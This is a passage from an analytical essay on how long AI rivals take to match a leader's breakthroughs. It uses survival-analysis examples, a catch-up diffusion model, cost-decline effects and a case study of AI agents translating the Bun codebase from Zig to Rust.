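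Rivals will probably match any single new breakthrough within six months. The slow cases matter more for estimating which leads a company holds at a given time. Suppose the leader makes one breakthrough a month, and rivals match four-fifths of them in six months and the rest in five years. Once this pattern is established, the leader will have about 16.8 unmatched breakthroughs at a time, of which 4.8 are fast cases and 12 are slow ones. Slow cases are therefore a fifth of the breakthroughs but 71 per cent of the leads. In this example, any lead that has lasted seven months must be a slow case, so its age is good evidence that it will last much longer.

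Slow cases also matter more to a follower that needs several breakthroughs at once. If it needs four, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being slow to match, the chance that at least one is slow is 59 per cent. One slow breakthrough delays the whole project unless the follower finds a substitute.

The lags that evaluators measured for language models in 2026 already reflect any ingredients that are slow to copy and affect test scores, because a follower without them would score badly. Averaging those lags with Waymo's would add a delay that language model developers don't face. The slow cases are more relevant to forecasts about a new kind of breakthrough, which rivals might match quickly or slowly.

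### Counting the breakthroughs nobody has matched

Leaving out unmatched cases makes matching look faster than it is, because slow cases are more likely to be unmatched. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, showed this with 1,000 simulated patients. The true median time to the event was 25, in arbitrary units, but leaving out the patients whose observation ended before the event, about 31 per cent of them, gave a median of 22.1.

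*Survival analysis*, a set of methods for timing events when some have not happened yet, gave an estimate of 25.1. Here the event would be a rival matching the breakthrough. The name comes from studies of deaths, but researchers outside medicine use the methods too, according to *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works through the matches from fastest to slowest. At each match, it calculates the fraction of breakthroughs still under observation that remained unmatched, and it multiplies these fractions together. Suppose rivals have matched six of ten breakthroughs, after 4, 6, 6, 9, 14 and 30 months. The other four are still unmatched and are now 5, 12, 24 and 48 months old.

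| Month | Unmatched and under observation | Matched that month | Estimated share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 56% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 42% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 21% |

At month 6, eight breakthroughs are under observation, because rivals have already matched one and another is only five months old. Rivals match two of the eight that month, so the estimate falls from 90 per cent to 90 × 6/8 = 67.5 per cent. The five-month-old breakthrough counts as unmatched for its five months and then leaves the calculation.

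The median lag is 14 months, the first month at which the estimated share of breakthroughs still unmatched is below half. The median is 7.5 months for the six matched cases alone, and 10.5 if the other four are counted as matched today. The mean can't be calculated because about a fifth of breakthroughs go unmatched for more than 30 months, and nobody knows how much longer. Even if rivals matched all of those by month 48, the mean would be about 21 months, compared with 11.5 for the matched cases alone.

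The method assumes that a breakthrough whose tracking ends before rivals match it would have taken about as long to match as the others. This is doubtful in AI, because only old breakthroughs can show long lags. If rivals now match breakthroughs faster, the estimate will overstate how many of today's leads will last for years.

If we follow individual rivals instead of breakthroughs, those that give up need different treatment, because a company such as Argo AI can't match anyone after it has closed. Suppose five of ten rivals quit in the first year, and two of the other five match the leader in the second. Treating the five that quit as if they were still trying gives a 40 per cent chance of matching within two years, when only 20 per cent of the rivals did. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which making the same mistake with patients who had died raised the estimated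 five-year risk of relapse from 31.6 to 51.5 per cent.

Lists of famous slow cases make follower lag look longer than it usually is, the opposite of the bias in records that drop unmatched cases. A breakthrough becomes known as hard to copy only after years without a match, so such a list can't contain a short lag. Alligon and colleagues describe a study that found Academy Award-winning actors lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference. Likewise, Waymo's long lead over Tesla proves that a five-year lag is possible but is very weak evidence of how common such lags are.

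### A follower that copies and does its own research

Gan models a follower that makes progress both by doing research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version:

follower's progress per month = *a* + *δ*(*F* − *F*_B)

The leader's capability is *F* and the follower's is *F*_B, so the gap between them is *F* − *F*_B. The follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap.

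In the full version, the follower's own research speeds up:

*dF*_B/*dt* = *a*_B *e*^(*γt*) *φ*(*F*_B)/*φ*(0) + *δ*(*F* − *F*_B)

The left side is the follower's rate of progress. On the right, *a*_B is the initial speed of its own research, and *e*^(*γt*) represents its research capacity, which doubles every year. The ratio *φ*(*F*_B)/*φ*(0) measures how much AI helps with the research. It rises tenfold as capability goes from 0 (an AI that can automate machine learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). If the follower overtakes the leader, the diffusion term becomes zero.

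Gan fitted the model to two targets, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The model meets them only if diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, which makes diffusion the source of 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

In the simple version, catching up takes longer than the lag because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower must at first gain 13.3 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research to fit the same two targets. That total of 16.7 points a month would close the gap in six months if it lasted. But once only 10 points remain, diffusion adds just 1.3 points a month, and the follower's total progress is down to 4.7.

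The share of a follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the exact lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag implies a share of 94 per cent, while an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent. Both lags are within the AI Futures Project's range.

If the follower did no research of its own, diffusion would leave a share *e*^(−*δt*) of the gap after *t* months. At 10.6 per cent a month, half of the gap would close in about 6.5 months and 90 per cent in about 22. Halving the rate would double these times to 13 and 43 months. Diffusion alone would never close the gap completely, so the follower needs its own research to catch up fully.

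### Why less diffusion can mean catching up sooner

Some features of the slow cases would lower the diffusion rate. Rivals learn less when the leader hides its method or withholds its product from them, and they learn slowly when the know-how is spread among hundreds of people. A chip shortage mainly reduces the follower's own research. Gan similarly treats hardware restrictions as reducing the follower's own research and better security for algorithms as reducing diffusion.

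Having to build a physical system can reduce both how much rivals learn from the leader and how fast they do their own research. Waymo's rivals can't download its driving experience or gather their own quickly. Amazon could read Google's papers about TPUs, so having to build hardware mainly slowed Amazon's own research.

Gan's results for a follower with less diffusion seem to contradict each other.

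| Change to the model | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion rate is halved | 14.9 |
| Same six-month lag, with diffusion supplying 61% of initial progress | 9.1 |
| Same six-month lag, with diffusion supplying 41% | 7.6 |
| Same six-month lag, with no diffusion | 6.0 |
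| Same six-month lag, no diffusion and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

Halving the diffusion rate makes the follower take longer to catch up. In the rows that keep the six-month lag, the follower makes up for the lost diffusion with more research of its own. A follower that has stayed within six months of the leader without copying must be good at research, and its research does not slow down as the gap closes.

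A new barrier to copying should therefore raise an estimate of catch-up time. But if we know that a follower is six months behind, evidence that it copies very little should lower the estimate. Gan's main calibration implies that the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its computing power. If Chinese developers' research achieves more than that, and they are six months behind, they would need less than a year to catch up.

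The table's 14.9-month figure is also based on the assumption that diffusion slows on the day the leader halts. A barrier that had already been there for years would have a larger effect. In the 100-point example, both sides start out advancing by 16.7 points a month. If the diffusion rate halves while the leader keeps going, the follower falls further behind until the gap approaches 200 points, where half the rate on twice the gap again gives 16.7 points a month. The lag is then 12 months and the catch-up time 24. But the lag grows slowly, from six months to only nine after ten months, so a recent measurement could miss most of the effect of a new barrier.

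A single diffusion rate also hides the difference between things that are easy and hard to copy. Suppose that 80 per cent of the leader's advantage diffuses at 15 per cent a month and the rest at 1.5 per cent. The gap closes at 12.3 per cent a month at first, but after two years 16 per cent of it would remain, nearly all in the part that is hard to copy. A forecaster who assumed that the initial rate would continue would expect only about 5 per cent to remain.

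Theft could shorten the lag instead. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is far from able to stop a determined government. A follower that stole the leader's trained model would close most of the gap in a day, and a monthly rate of catching up can't represent such a sudden change.

### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

Followers can also reach old milestones without copying anyone, because training keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more groups can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the *access effect* in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the *performance effect*. A leader with a large budget therefore reaches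 each new capability first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

A follower's lag depends on how much smaller its budget is than the leader's and how fast costs fall. Two years after GPT-3, Mosaic claimed it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be two years behind, and one with a hundredth would be four years behind. Zhipu's lag in 2026 was much shorter than would be expected from its budget, so it must have had another source of progress, such as diffusion.

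Leaders can widen the gap by raising their budgets or by keeping their improvements to themselves. Pilz and colleagues give custom chips as an example, because a company probably pays less for its own chips than it charges outsiders to rent them. Rivals were slow to match TPUs, which could therefore have helped Google stay ahead in AI models too, although OpenAI still overtook Google using Nvidia's chips.

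The performance effect weakens when there is little left to improve. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the largest budget gives little advantage there now. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will have a similar effect on AI in general. In their model, even companies that increase their computing power exponentially faster than others eventually gain little from it.

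Some of the same researchers later showed that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures it. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that a follower with a fixed budget eventually converges with the leader on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On many measures without a limit, the leader keeps or extends its advantage. The proofs concern the distant future and don't give a date for convergence.

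The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. Suppose the leader's taxis complete 99.99 per cent of rides without a serious error and a follower's complete 99.9 per cent. The gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but if each ran 500,000 rides a week, the leader would have 50 serious errors and the follower 500. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power for training.

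Driverless taxis may look harder to match than language models partly because people judge taxis by rare failures and often judge language models by test scores that have a maximum. This can't be the whole reason, because open models also trail by only a few months on the length of the software tasks they can complete, which has no upper limit.

### What AI agents make easier to copy

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job would have taken three engineers a year. It took him 11 days and about $165,000 of AI usage at list prices, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once.

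Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers were separate from the writer because Claude, like a human programmer, tends to favor its own work. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from building, and kept working until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million checks.

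The result still had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did necessary work, and Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program.

Sumner had a much easier task than a rival that has seen only a demonstration. He had written the first version of Bun himself and had all of its code. The tests also worked for either language, so the agents could find and fix each mistake separately. Theories of imitation predict fast copying in that situation, even of a very complicated product. A company that had only seen Waymo's cars on the road would have no such tests.

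Agents should help most when a follower has a detailed description to work from and a quick way to check the result. The OpenFold team had DeepMind's paper and trained model but had to write its own training code. Agents could probably now write much of that code in days, but they would not remove the need for the four million hours of computation that went into OpenFold's data. Agents could also help chip companies write compilers and adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips, which would lower one of the main barriers to matching TPUs.

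Agents help much less with a shortage of chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing the best models, and says democracies are substantially ahead in it. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it competes with Chinese developers and wants the United States to protect this lead. Even so, software can't replace a missing factory. An agent may help a company design a chip sooner, but the company still has to wait for its turn on TSMC's production lines.

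Road testing also takes time that agents can't save by writing the software faster. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need about eight months to cover the 14 million miles required to compare their serious crashes with those of human drivers.

Leaders also have agents, often better ones. Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic, which owns Bun, had not yet released. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was later unavailable for a time because of American export controls. If the best agents stay inside the leading companies, or inside one country, they could speed up the leader's research more than the follower's. Followers would then reach old milestones sooner without getting closer to the leader's current level.

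Even if everyone had the same agents, the agents would shorten fast cases proportionally more than slow ones. Sumner's project went about 30 times as fast as he estimated it would have with human engineers. If agents sped up all software work that much, and rivals started on the day of the demonstration, a six-month project with five months of software would take 1.2 months. A 60-month project with 24 months of software would still take almost 37. With the opening example's 80:20 mix of fast and slow cases, the median lag would fall from 6 months to 1.2 and the mean from 16.8 to 8.3. At any moment, slow cases would make up 89 per cent of the leader's unmatched breakthroughs, up from 71 per cent.
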